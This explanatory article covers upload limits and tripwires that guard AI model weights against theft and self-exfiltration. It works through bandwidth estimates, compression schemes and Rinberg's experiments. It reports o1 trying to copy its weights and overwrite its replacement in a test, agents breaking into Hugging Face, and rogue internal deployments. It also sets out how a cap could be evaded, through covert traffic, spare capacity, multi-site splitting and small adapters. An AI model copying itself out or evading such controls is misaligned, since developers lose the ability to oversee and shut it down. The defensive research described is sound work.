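# Upload limits and tripwires against AI systems copying out their own weights

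## What is an upload limit on model weights, and what is it meant to stop?

An upload limit is an enforced cap on how much data may leave the computers holding an AI model. It is meant to stop anyone, including the model itself, from copying the model to machines that its developer does not control. A leading model fills terabytes (a terabyte, or TB, is a trillion bytes), while a typical written answer takes up a few thousand bytes, so a developer can hope to set a limit that lets answers through but makes copying the model take months or years. The limit can be a rate, in bytes per second, or a total budget, in bytes per day or over the whole life of the model. Security engineers call data leaving a defined boundary "egress", so an upload limit is also called an egress limit or egress bandwidth control.

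### What the weights are and where they sit

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them little by little on huge amounts of text until the model predicts and answers well. The weights contain what the model has learned, and the program that uses them is short by comparison.

The size of the file is the number of parameters times the storage each one takes. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each takes up 1 trillion bytes, or 1 TB. At 16 bits per parameter, which is common for uncompressed weights, the same model takes up 2 TB. A short book of 70,000 words is about 400 kilobytes as plain text, so 1 TB can hold more than two million of them.

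A developer can't keep the weights locked away in storage while the model is in use, because the chips need them in fast memory to compute each token (a word or a piece of one) of a reply. Every inference server, a machine that runs a trained model to answer requests, therefore holds either all the weights or a part of them, with neighboring servers holding the rest. These servers also have to answer customers at all hours. In a report on protecting weights, the American research organization RAND (2024) lists this need for constant availability among the things that limit how far a developer can isolate a commercial model.

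Anyone who obtains a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of training it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a stolen model takes only suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's layout, which a thief might work out from the weights themselves. Misuse also becomes harder to monitor, according to NTIA, a US government agency that studied models with openly published weights, because people who run a model on their own machines need not share any data with its developer. RAND counts at least one case so far, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

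### Theft, self-exfiltration and rogue deployment

A model "getting out" can mean any of three different events, and an upload limit is relevant to only two of them.

The most familiar threat is theft by people. The egress limits in *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were meant to stop human thieves. The accompanying full report lists the adversaries in scope, including hacktivists, criminal gangs, corporate spies and "basic insiders". Anthropic left nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope, and the list does not include an AI system acting on its own.

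Self-exfiltration is an AI system copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two examples of catastrophic risk: a model that could help produce weapons of mass destruction if someone stole it, and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". The difference matters for defense because an escaping model starts inside the developer's systems. The *Threat model* section of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), a draft standard for guarding models against the most capable states, classifies models that try to exfiltrate themselves as a distinct form of insider threat.

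Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, explains why it matters if a model leaves its developer's servers, in remarks a forum user excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*. His rule of thumb is that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. If it runs on someone else's, the developer would have to ask the owners to switch it off, and they may be slow or unwilling. Because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to track down, he thinks this loss of control is probably impossible to reverse.

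Early evidence that a model would try to copy out its own weights is limited. Willison's *OpenAI o1 system card* quotes a description of a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model found memos, supposedly from its developers, that described it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy out what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model. The setup practically invited this behavior, and the attempts don't show that a model could get terabytes of data past a real network boundary.

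In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as the model-testing organization METR later reported. The break-in made the risk of an AI copying out its own weights less hypothetical, but people easily confuse that risk with escape from a test environment. Escaping does not by itself put the weights within reach, because an agent's commands usually run on a different machine from the one that holds them. Contributors to the forum thread *But have the weights left the server* argued over whether this separation had held, without settling the question. One thought it unlikely that the weights had gone, while another, who claimed no expertise in computer security, gathered from a conference talk that the model had gained full control of the machine it was running on.

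An upload limit can't stop a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI runs without authorization on its developer's own hardware, because no weights need to leave. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded in 2026 that models at four leading companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal" deployments of this kind, though they were still very bad at key parts of the process.

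Human intruders could also hack the data center and use the model there, as Ryan Greenblatt concedes in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which set out the upload-limit proposal. He thinks this could still cause huge problems, but is much less bad than losing the weights because the developer might eventually notice.

An upload limit addresses theft and self-exfiltration, but only when the weights leave over a network. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that weights can leave a data center physically, for instance on a hard drive carried out the front door, or through the internet connection. The physical route calls for guards and searches.

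### Why the size of the file helps the defender

Most computer security aims to keep intruders out, or to keep them from reaching anything valuable once they are in. An upload limit is designed for cases where those defenses have failed. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes the extreme version, in which attackers who completely control the inference servers still cannot get the weights out, because the total amount of data the servers can ever send is too small.

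An intruder who controls all the software on a server can disguise data, split it up, or hide it inside ordinary traffic, but can't send it faster than the connection can carry it. Rinberg, who took up the proposal two years later in a paper with Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr and others, introduces it with the example of a data center that has a single wire to the outside. If the wire has a fixed capacity, there is a minimum time needed to move a file of a given size, however clever the intruder is.

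An upload limit works only under two conditions. Whatever enforces the limit must be out of the intruder's reach, or the intruder will raise it. The model's legitimate output must also be small relative to its weights, or a limit low enough to protect them would block the developer's normal business. Greenblatt expects the lifetime output of a developer's best model to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, and calls this ratio the main uncertainty in the scheme. An intruder can also shrink the file before sending it, which reduces the minimum upload but doesn't eliminate it.

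Few other secrets are large enough for an upload limit to protect. Greenblatt gives the examples of source code and dissidents' emails, which are small enough to slip out under almost any limit. Methods and know-how for improving AI models are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND makes a similar point about a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize, unlike a terabyte of weights.

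RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, with a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte of output each. A researcher who used the whole quota to steal a 1 TB model would need a thousand months, or about 83 years. But RAND also suggests a limit of, for example, 50 such accounts, and 50 accounts acting together would finish in 20 months. That is 60% of the weights in a year, far above the 1% a year that RAND suggests in the same passage as a ceiling on total output. An intruder who takes over many accounts gets their combined quotas, so the ceiling has to apply to total output by all routes.

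### Hard caps and tripwires

An upload limit is a hard cap on outgoing data. It makes copying the weights take so long that the attempt fails, or the model is out of date by the time it succeeds. A tripwire makes copying visible through a preset condition on traffic or behavior that, when met, raises an alarm or cuts the connection. One such condition might be a server suddenly sending ten times its usual volume of data.

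An upload limit and a tripwire each make up for a weakness in the other. Without a limit, an alarm may leave too little time to act. A network line of 100 gigabits per second, which is not unusual in a data center, carries 1 TB in 80 seconds, so if an alarm goes off halfway through, the staff have 40 seconds to understand it and respond. A limit without monitoring only delays the copy, and an AI system or a foreign intelligence service may be able to wait. With both in place, the copying takes long enough for people to investigate, and the limit doesn't have to prevent a complete copy for the model's entire life.

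A low upload limit also makes theft easier to detect. When the servers have little spare capacity, an intruder has to displace much of their legitimate traffic to send out stolen data, and users or monitoring systems may notice. With more spare capacity, the stolen data could go out alongside the normal traffic. Greenblatt thinks this alone could be a substantial obstacle, even if the limit is too high to rule out copying altogether.

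Anthropic's controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments where it keeps its model weights, and its security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking them. The company aims to set the rate low enough that even an attacker who has otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. In May 2025 this was still a goal for the future, and Anthropic described the controls as preliminary. It gave no figure for the rate in its announcement, and in its fuller report it called the controls a "more unique, experimental control" alongside its more conventional measures. Anthropic did report that the work had already helped it learn where its data was going, which it had to find out before it could limit outgoing data.

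### Where the proposal came from

The most detailed early statement of the idea is Greenblatt (2024), *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 6 February 2024. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carries the same post under another title. Greenblatt expected that similar proposals were already well known, and thought his contribution was the detail. He credited discussions with Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes, Fabien Roger and others, and was unsure who had come up with which part.

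In the Redwood Research post, he says that he is not a security expert, that he had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours thinking about the topic, and that no expert had reviewed the text. He guessed there was a 25% chance that the scheme could, fairly cheaply, force attackers who wanted the weights to defeat the data center's physical security. He was much more confident, at about 60%, that compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees.

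RAND was working on the same problem at the time. Greenblatt's post refers to a RAND report on defending weights, which must be the 2023 interim version, because the final report did not come out until spring 2024. RAND announced it on 30 May in the newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). For the final report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies. The report covers upload limits in two lists. The first contains urgent priorities, most of which RAND considered feasible within about a year. One of these is hardening the interfaces through which people use the weights, and an output quota is one way to do that. The second list includes physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. RAND says the measures in this list are more advanced and might take years to develop, so developers should start on them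 soon.

In *Preventing AI's from Taking Over the World*, the blogger awestover divides AI takeover stories into two parts, one where the AI takes over the lab and one covering what happens afterwards, and collects ideas for blocking the path from the first to the second. Self-exfiltration is one such path, and an upload limit would be one way to try to block it.

Greenblatt argues that an upload limit would take little effort because counting and restricting bytes on a few cables is much simpler than securing every program on every server. Some experts told RAND that limiting output was an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming that use.

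## How long would a cap delay the copying of a model?

### The basic formula

How long a copy takes depends on the size of the payload, the cap, and the covert share. The payload is the data an intruder has to get out, usually the complete weights. The covert share is the fraction of permitted egress that the intruder can use for hidden data without anyone noticing.

time = payload size ÷ (cap × covert share)

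*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) gives a figure of 100 GB a day for its single wire. Under a cap of that size, an intruder who uses the whole allowance needs 10 days to copy out a 1 TB model (1,000 GB ÷ 100 GB per day). An intruder who can use only 1% of the allowance gets 1 GB out each day and needs 1,000 days, about two years and nine months. Compressing the weights first would shorten both times by the same factor.

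The 10-day figure applies to an intruder who crowds out all the customers' answers without trying to hide, and the developer has those 10 days to cut the connection. An intruder who stays hidden would need 1,000 days. Rinberg describes this as a trade-off, since taking more data per day raises the risk of getting caught.

A lower cap makes copying take longer. At 1 GB a day, even the smash-and-grab would take 1,000 days. But the cap can't be lower than the traffic the developer has to send its customers, which Rinberg calls the main challenge. So if the copying uses the whole cap, the delay can't exceed the size of the weights divided by the daily customer traffic. For a 1 TB model whose customers receive 1 TB of text a day, that is at most one day.

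### Greenblatt's argument about lifetime output

Greenblatt argues that the ratio of output to weights should be fairly favorable to a cap for a developer's best model. A developer divides its computing power between training a model and running it. If customers were going to run vastly more tokens through the model than it was trained on, the developer would have done better to spend more on training and sell a better model. He therefore expects use to involve at most one or two orders of magnitude more tokens than training, and possibly fewer tokens than training.

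Greenblatt then relates training tokens to model size using DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling rule. Under this rule, a developer gets the best model for a given training budget by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. He concludes that a model's lifetime tokens and its parameters might be roughly similar in number.

A model's total output could be a few times the size of its weights or hundreds of times, depending on how much customers use it. Suppose a 1 TB model has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and its customers' use also comes to 20 trillion tokens, a tenth of them output. The model then writes 2 trillion tokens over its life. Each token takes up about 2 bytes if the server sends its number in the model's vocabulary instead of its letters, so the total is 4 TB, four times the size of the weights. If customers use the model 100 times as much, the top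 of Greenblatt's range, the total is 400 TB.

The defender can set a lower cap because models read far more tokens than they write, and what they read never has to leave the data center. Many large models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. They may therefore have more parameters for the same running cost, and more parameters take longer to upload.

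The argument's weak point is its assumption that developers follow the Chinchilla rule, which minimizes the cost of training and ignores the cost of running the model. A developer with many customers can save money by training a smaller model for longer. Greenblatt gives gpt-3.5-turbo as a probable example and accepts that the scheme may protect such models less well, or at a higher cost. In a reply to a reader, he guessed that for the best models this might weaken the argument by an order of magnitude or so.

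### The GPT-6 estimate

Greenblatt used the example of a hypothetical GPT-6 to show that an upload cap could be feasible. He assumed that GPT-4's weights take up about 1 TB after compression and that each generation uses 100 times the training compute of the one before. Under the Chinchilla rule, that means ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, so GPT-5's weights would take up 10 TB and GPT-6's would take up 100 TB.

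He chose an output that he considered obviously massive. GPT-6 writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, which is 800 trillion tokens for 8 billion people. If compression got each token down to 0.1 bits, a figure he calls optimistic, the books would take 80 trillion bits, or 10 TB. Servers that can send only 10 TB in total can't leak a 100 TB file, even if an intruder controls all the traffic.

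Greenblatt later checked the figure of 800 trillion tokens against a public claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. He assumed that GPT-4 produced a tenth of those words, or roughly 2 trillion tokens in six months, and multiplied by ten for each later generation. This gave 200 trillion tokens for GPT-6, a quarter of the original figure.

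Most of the safety margin comes from the compression. At 2 bytes per token, the same books would take up 1,600 TB, 16 times the size of the model. At 1 bit per token, they would take up 100 TB, the same as the model. A small experiment accompanying the post got slightly below 1 bit per token. The estimate also depends on models growing tenfold with each generation.

### Traffic and model sizes in 2026

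Later figures allow a rough test of both assumptions. Companies publish how many tokens their models process, but rarely how much text they send out. Most of the tokens processed are input, which doesn't count against a cap on egress. The input is the customer's question, any attached documents, and the conversation so far, which the model has to process again at every turn.

Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB, so a cap alone would delay copying by about one day. He starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He counts 2 bytes per token, assumes that half the tokens are output (though he says the true share is likely lower), and guesses that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. However, he writes that a trillion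 tokens at 2 bytes each come to 500 GB, when they come to 2 TB. Correcting this error raises his estimate of OpenAI's output to 4 TB a day.

The assumption that half the tokens are output errs in the opposite direction, making the estimate too high. A commenter on Rinberg's post put the share at about 10%, based on OpenRouter's numbers, which lowers the corrected estimate to 0.8 TB. Rinberg also gathered figures from about 20 colleagues who work with AI models and agents. Their incoming traffic was about 20 times their outgoing traffic, which puts output near 5%. His estimate of 1 TB is therefore still the right order of magnitude, partly by luck, because the errors offset each other.

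The same commenter started from a higher figure for OpenAI of 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. That covers its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) but not ChatGPT. If 10% of those tokens are output, that is about 1.7 TB a day. For Google, he started from about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, which gives 7 TB of output a day, or 700 GB per data center if Google runs its models in ten of them, though he didn't know the real number. Allowing for growth since then, he estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data center per day, compared with model sizes of 1 to 10 TB. Rinberg largely agreed.

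He allowed for faster growth than occurred. He extrapolated a sixteenfold rise in eight months, but Google's products processed just over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, about three times the figure for the previous July, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. His range still holds up. If 10% of those tokens are output, they come to about 21 TB of text a day, or 2 TB for each of ten data centers. Even this may overstate the text that reaches users, because totals like Google's mostly reflect computing effort, as The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues about an earlier figure.

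Traffic on Google's API is a better guide to how much text customers pay to receive, and it has grown quickly. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reports over 10 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion the quarter before. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported about 22 billion in July 2026, up from 16 billion. By 28 October the figure was nearly 32 billion, more than four times the level a year earlier, according to the statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). That is about 46 trillion tokens a day. Google doesn't say how many of them are output, but if 10% are, its API sends out 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 9 TB, each day.

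At that rate, Google's API would produce 800 trillion output tokens in less than six months. Greenblatt chose that amount, equal to a book for every human, because it seemed obviously massive. However, Google's API traffic is spread over all of its models, not only the best one.

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, models are smaller than he assumed. The commenter cites Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, as saying that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 has 6 trillion. At 4 to 8 bits per parameter, the older models take up 1.5 to 3 TB and Grok 5 takes up 3 to 6 TB. Anthropic wrote of "multi-terabyte model weights" in a risk report of February 2026. These sizes are far below 100 TB. With 800 trillion tokens of output and a 3 TB model, even compression to 0.1 bits per token would leave 10 TB of legitimate traffic, more than three times the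 size of the weights. On these figures, a cap can slow copying but can't rule it out over the model's whole life, unless the best model accounts for only a small part of the traffic.

The table applies the formula to these estimates. It assumes that the cap equals average traffic and that nobody compresses anything.

| Estimate | Weights | Cap per day | Time at full use | Time at 10% covert share | Time at 1% covert share |
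|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 TB | 100 GB | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| Rinberg, for OpenAI | 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days |
| Commenter's range, best case for the defender | 10 TB | 1 TB | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| Commenter's range, worst case | 1 TB | 10 TB | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 10 days |
| Google's API as a whole, with an assumed 3 TB model | 3 TB | 9 TB | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days |

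Another commenter on Rinberg's post objected to the one-day figure, arguing that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed. A developer can use the copying times at full use of the cap to work out how fast it has to respond.

As traffic grows, an intruder can copy out a model faster, even if the covert share of the traffic stays the same. A reader of Greenblatt's post calculated that if an intruder could hide 128 bytes in each conversation, copying out a 0.64 TB model would take about 500 months at 10 million conversations a month, but five months at a billion.

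### Small models and hidden reasoning

In a later comment on his post, Greenblatt wrote that the scheme looked somewhat less compelling because developers, OpenAI in particular, had moved toward smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 100 GB, and copying them out under a cap of 100 GB a day would take about one day.

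Models like o1-mini also write long chains of reasoning before they answer. This gives developers a reason to keep models small, since every extra token costs money to compute. But users typically don't need to see the reasoning, so it can stay inside the data center. Greenblatt softened his conclusion for this reason. He thought o1 and o3 probably used more computing per token sent to the user than GPT-4 did at its release, even if the models were smaller.

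Since then, the largest models have reached several terabytes, while cheaper ones still handle much of the traffic. Pichai calls Google's cheaper Flash series the company's "workhorse". If both kinds share one boundary, the cap has to be high enough for the cheaper model's output, so the large model is less protected than it would be under a cap set for its own traffic. A developer could avoid this by running its largest model on separate servers with their own cap.

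### Pictures, speech and video

All the estimates so far count only text. A typical answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus to a competition math problem is about 1,083 tokens, by Rinberg's count, or a little over 2 kilobytes. A 1-megabyte picture is as large as about 450 such answers. A one-minute video at 5 megabits per second is nearly 40 megabytes, or about 17,000 answers. These formats are already compressed, so a developer has less to gain by compressing them further.

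Output of this kind is growing too. Pichai says the number of people creating videos in the Gemini app each day has risen by 40% since Google launched its Omni model in May 2026. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reports that Gemini models generated more than 1.5 billion pieces of advertising material in the third quarter of 2026. Many of these may be short lines of text, but if one in ten were a 1-megabyte picture, those pictures would add 1.6 TB a day, more than Rinberg's estimate for all of OpenAI's text.

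Separate servers would also help here, if a separate model makes the pictures. A single model that writes, speaks and draws has to send all its output through the same boundary. Speech is the easiest to handle, because the main model can send text for a small model outside the boundary to read aloud.

### Spare capacity, overhead and staff use

Customers don't spread their requests evenly over the day. If peak traffic is three times the average, a service that averages 1 TB a day needs a connection that can carry 3 TB a day, which leaves an average of 2 TB a day unused. An intruder who used only this spare capacity could copy a 1 TB model in about 12 hours without delaying any customer's answer, unless an alarm went off. This is why the commenter who raised the objection about failed requests thought that spare capacity matters as much as total bandwidth.

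A daily budget leaves less unused allowance than a speed limit, because it only has to cover the busiest day, while a speed limit has to cover the busiest second. On its own, a daily budget would let an intruder send the whole day's allowance within minutes. A developer can combine the two, using the speed limit to cap peaks and the budget to cap the day's total.

An ordinary internet packet carries at least 40 bytes of addressing and control information in addition to its data, so a service that sends each 2-byte token in its own packet uses 21 times as much capacity as the tokens alone. Greenblatt suggests bundling the answers to, say, 128 queries into one message and sending it only after every ten tokens or so, perhaps with a custom protocol.

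The developer's own staff also use the model. They run automated tests with huge numbers of queries and may want to download the server logs for analysis. Greenblatt acknowledged that internal use could account for a large part of all output, but saw no particular reason it would undermine his estimate, as long as massive logs were handled with some care. If it did, the developer could move much of the staff's work into an adjacent data center with similar safeguards. The weights might still leak into that data center, but the developer would at least control the hardware there.

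### Many sites

Large developers run the same model in several data centers, so each site can have a lower cap, which slows an intruder who gets into only one of them. If ten sites equally shared the 9 TB a day of Google's API traffic, each could be capped at about 0.9 TB a day, and a 3 TB model would take more than three days to leave any one site, even if the copy used the whole cap. An intruder in all ten could send a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in eight hours.

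An AI trying to copy itself might well be able to upload from several sites at once, because the same model runs at every site. Its copies would still have to coordinate and get past the defenses at each one. To keep a split upload from shortening the delay, a developer has to count outgoing data across all its sites together or make sure that a break-in at one doesn't spread to the others.

### Small adapters

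Sometimes the payload is much smaller than a full model. An organization may take a model whose weights are public and train a private adapter for it, a small add-on file that adjusts the model for particular work. The most common kind is a LoRA. Anyone can download the base model, so an intruder has to steal only the adapter. An AI system built this way would also need to send out only its adapter to make a working copy of itself elsewhere.

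Rinberg estimates that such an adapter is 10 to 200 MB. His group of about 20 colleagues receives around 5 GB of model output a week, or 0.7 GB a day. If the cap were set at that level, a 10 MB adapter could be copied out in about 20 minutes and a 200 MB one in about seven hours (he rounds this up to eight). His standard case, 100 MB under a cap of 1 GB a day, takes 2.4 hours. To delay a 100 MB adapter for 100 days when copying uses the whole cap, the cap would have to be 1 MB a day, and the group's ordinary work needs 700 times that.

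## How far can ordinary output be compressed to allow a tighter cap?

A developer can't set the cap below the traffic its customers need, but it can shrink that traffic by compressing it. If compression cuts the daily output to a tenth of its size, the developer can lower the cap by the same factor, and copying out the weights at the maximum allowed rate takes ten times as long. An intruder who controls the servers could switch off the compression, but that wouldn't raise the cap.

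Ordinary compression programs such as gzip use repeated strings to reduce most text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it can predict much of what comes next. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used such predictions to shrink Wikipedia articles to roughly a tenth of their size.

### How arithmetic coding works

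These results use arithmetic coding, which needs a model that gives a probability for every possible next token. The sender and receiver must have the same model. A token with probability p takes about −log2(p) bits to encode, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit. At 99%, a token takes about 0.0145 bits, so a hundred such tokens in a row take about a bit and a half. A surprising token, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, takes about 10 bits.

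A token can take up less than one bit because the coder turns the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. It divides that range among the possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps only the part for the actual first token. Then it divides this part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the first token had a probability of one half and the second a probability of one quarter, the range is now an eighth of its original width, and pointing to it takes about 3 bits. Likely tokens hardly narrow the range, so they add almost nothing to the length of the number. The decoder divides the range in the same way and, at each step, picks the token whose part contains the number.

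This compression is lossless. The average compressed size depends on how unpredictable the text is, plus a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. A developer can therefore save bits with a better predictor or more predictable text.

### From the strong model to the customer

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt splits the service into an inner data center, the only place that holds the strong model's weights, and an outer one that deals with customers. He puts a weaker model in both to serve as the shared model. The strong model can't be the shared model because its weights would then have to be in both data centers.

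The outer data center gives each request an ID and passes it in. The strong model writes an answer, and the inner copy of the weak model supplies the probabilities used to compress it into a short string of bits. Only this string and the ID go back out. The outer data center decodes the answer with its own copy of the weak model and sends the customer the full text.

The outer data center has to send customers uncompressed answers, so it can't have a tight cap. Someone who broke into it could copy out the weak model much faster than the strong one, so the weak model should be one whose weights are already public or whose theft the developer could tolerate. Greenblatt suggested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 for a service running GPT-5. A more capable model in the outer data center would predict the answers better, but its theft would do more damage.

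Greenblatt would train the weak model to imitate the strong one. He would also train the strong model to write short answers that stay close to the weak model's predictions, to the extent that this doesn't reduce their quality. Developers already use a similar arrangement, called speculative decoding, to speed up large models. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them. Greenblatt expects training for compression to be almost the same as training for speculative decoding.

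Chatbots often choose their words partly at random, which makes their output harder to compress. If the strong model picks one of four equally likely words, sending the pick takes 2 bits, even if the weak model predicted the odds perfectly. In Greenblatt's scheme, the outer data center also sends in a seed, a number that starts a random number generator, so both sides can use the same random numbers. In principle, the weak model could then often make the same pick by itself, and only real differences between the two models would require extra bits. Greenblatt wasn't certain which coding scheme would work best.

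### Roger's experiment

Greenblatt described himself as "radically uncertain" about how far output could be compressed, but he thought hundredfold compression was plausible, which led to his optimistic figure of 0.1 bits per token. Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the post's appendix to estimate the order of magnitude. He used Pythia, a family of open research models in several sizes, and Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. He trained a larger model on the Alpaca answers, trained a smaller model on answers the larger one had written, and then measured how well the smaller model predicted further answers from the larger one. Each step used a different part of the data, so the smaller model couldn't score well by memorizing the test answers.

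The output compressed to less than 1 bit per token. For a given gap in size, bigger pairs of models needed fewer bits, which is encouraging for a developer whose models are far bigger than Pythia. But the post says scale alone is unlikely to bring the figure below 0.1 bits. The most promising further measure it names is training the larger model so that the smaller one can predict its output more easily.

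A commercial service might compress its output less than this, for two reasons. Roger's larger model always wrote its most likely token, so there were no random choices to send. He also measured only the quality of the predictions and didn't run a coder between two machines, so his figure includes no overhead.

### Adapters for each topic

Rinberg and colleagues tested arithmetic coding on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Their shared model was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sorted the conversations by topic and trained a LoRA adapter for each of ten topics. On conversations held out from training, Mistral-7B alone reached an average compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) of 0.18. Adding the adapter for the right topic lowered the ratio to 0.09. An adapter for the wrong topic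 lowered it to 0.13, so more than half of the gain came from learning what such conversations look like in general.

These ratios define the original size as the number of tokens times the bits needed to pick one token from the model's vocabulary. Mistral-7B has 32,000 possible tokens, so each one takes log2(32,000), or about 15 bits. A ratio of 0.18 therefore means about 2.7 bits per token, and 0.09 means about 1.35. A token takes up more space as letters than as a 15-bit number, so any compression method gets a worse ratio against this baseline than against the size of the text as letters. This helps explain why gzip scored 0.77 on the same conversations.

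A live service has to choose an adapter for every answer. A simple search based on the customer's question found the right one only 55% of the time, but the compression ratio still came to 0.10, because a similar adapter compresses the answer almost as well. Both data centers have the question, so they can make the same choice without sending anything extra.

The results depended heavily on the kind of text. The ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.10 for conversations about code and from 0.11 to 0.05 for role-play. On WildChat, a second collection of chats, the average fell from 0.17 to 0.10. Adapters helped much less on Wikipedia, where the ratio fell only from 0.176 to 0.148. The paper concludes that chatbot conversations are about twice as compressible as Wikipedia, but it compares chats with adapters to Wikipedia without them, and the two are almost equal when both are compressed with Mistral-7B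 alone.

### Shorter answers

Customers often want a good answer and don't mind exactly how it is worded. This allows lossy compression, in which the text that arrives differs from the text the strong model wrote.

Rinberg and colleagues tried the simplest approach, asking the model to be brief. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Mistral-7B compressed the solutions to a ratio of 0.073. When Opus first rewrote each solution as briefly as it could while keeping enough to infer the answer, the ratio fell to 0.039. Keeping the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered it to 0.034, while keeping the most compressible of ten solutions without rewriting only lowered it to 0.063. On short Python programming tasks, rewriting cut the compressed size to about a quarter.

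The AIME rewrites were about four times shorter than the originals, but their compressed size only halved. The model mostly cut padding such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which the coder had already been compressing to almost nothing.

The researchers checked whether a rewrite kept the reasoning by masking the final answer in the original solution and testing whether the model could recover it from its own short version. They concede that a person might find that version harder to follow, even if a model can extract the answer. A weaker model outside the upload limit could perhaps expand it again, but might add mistakes. A customer who has asked for a contract or a finished program needs the exact text, so the developer would still need lossless compression for this traffic.

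### Ten yes-or-no questions

The most extreme method in the paper resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first tries to solve the problem alone. It then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether a particular step is right. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Each answer is one bit, so only ten bits have to leave the inner data center. The questions don't have to be sent in or out, because the inner data center can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones.

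Here the paper uses a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which gives a baseline of 16.6 bits per token. At that rate, a typical Opus solution to an AIME problem takes about 18,000 bits. Replacing it with 10 bits gives a compression ratio of 0.0006. For the shorter answers to Python tasks, the ratio is 0.0037.

The paper's main result covers problems that Haiku failed and Opus solved. After asking Opus ten questions, Haiku got 23% to 72% of these problems right on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Some of the improvement could come from giving Haiku more time to think, so the researchers also had Haiku answer its own questions without Opus.

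| Benchmark | Problems | Recovered when Opus answers | Recovered when Haiku answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
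| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku recovered 67% of them without any help. Across the eight rows, Opus's answers add an average of about 2 percentage points. In 31% of all recoveries, every answer was "yes", so Opus had corrected nothing. In one published example, the correct total for a shopping problem is $16. Haiku asked whether $16 was right, and Opus answered "no", apparently by mistake, but Haiku still ended up with the correct total.

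Opus may also have seen the reference answer to each problem, which no real service could give it. According to the paper's main text, the answering model saw these answers, but according to an appendix, it relied on its own solution in these results. In a variant where Opus definitely had only its own solution, its lead over Haiku fell from 2.7 percentage points to 0.1, averaged over the benchmarks and counting every problem that at least one of three Claude models had failed. That variant also added a judge that could stop the questioning early, which may account for part of the drop. With a different judge, the lead was 1.8 points.

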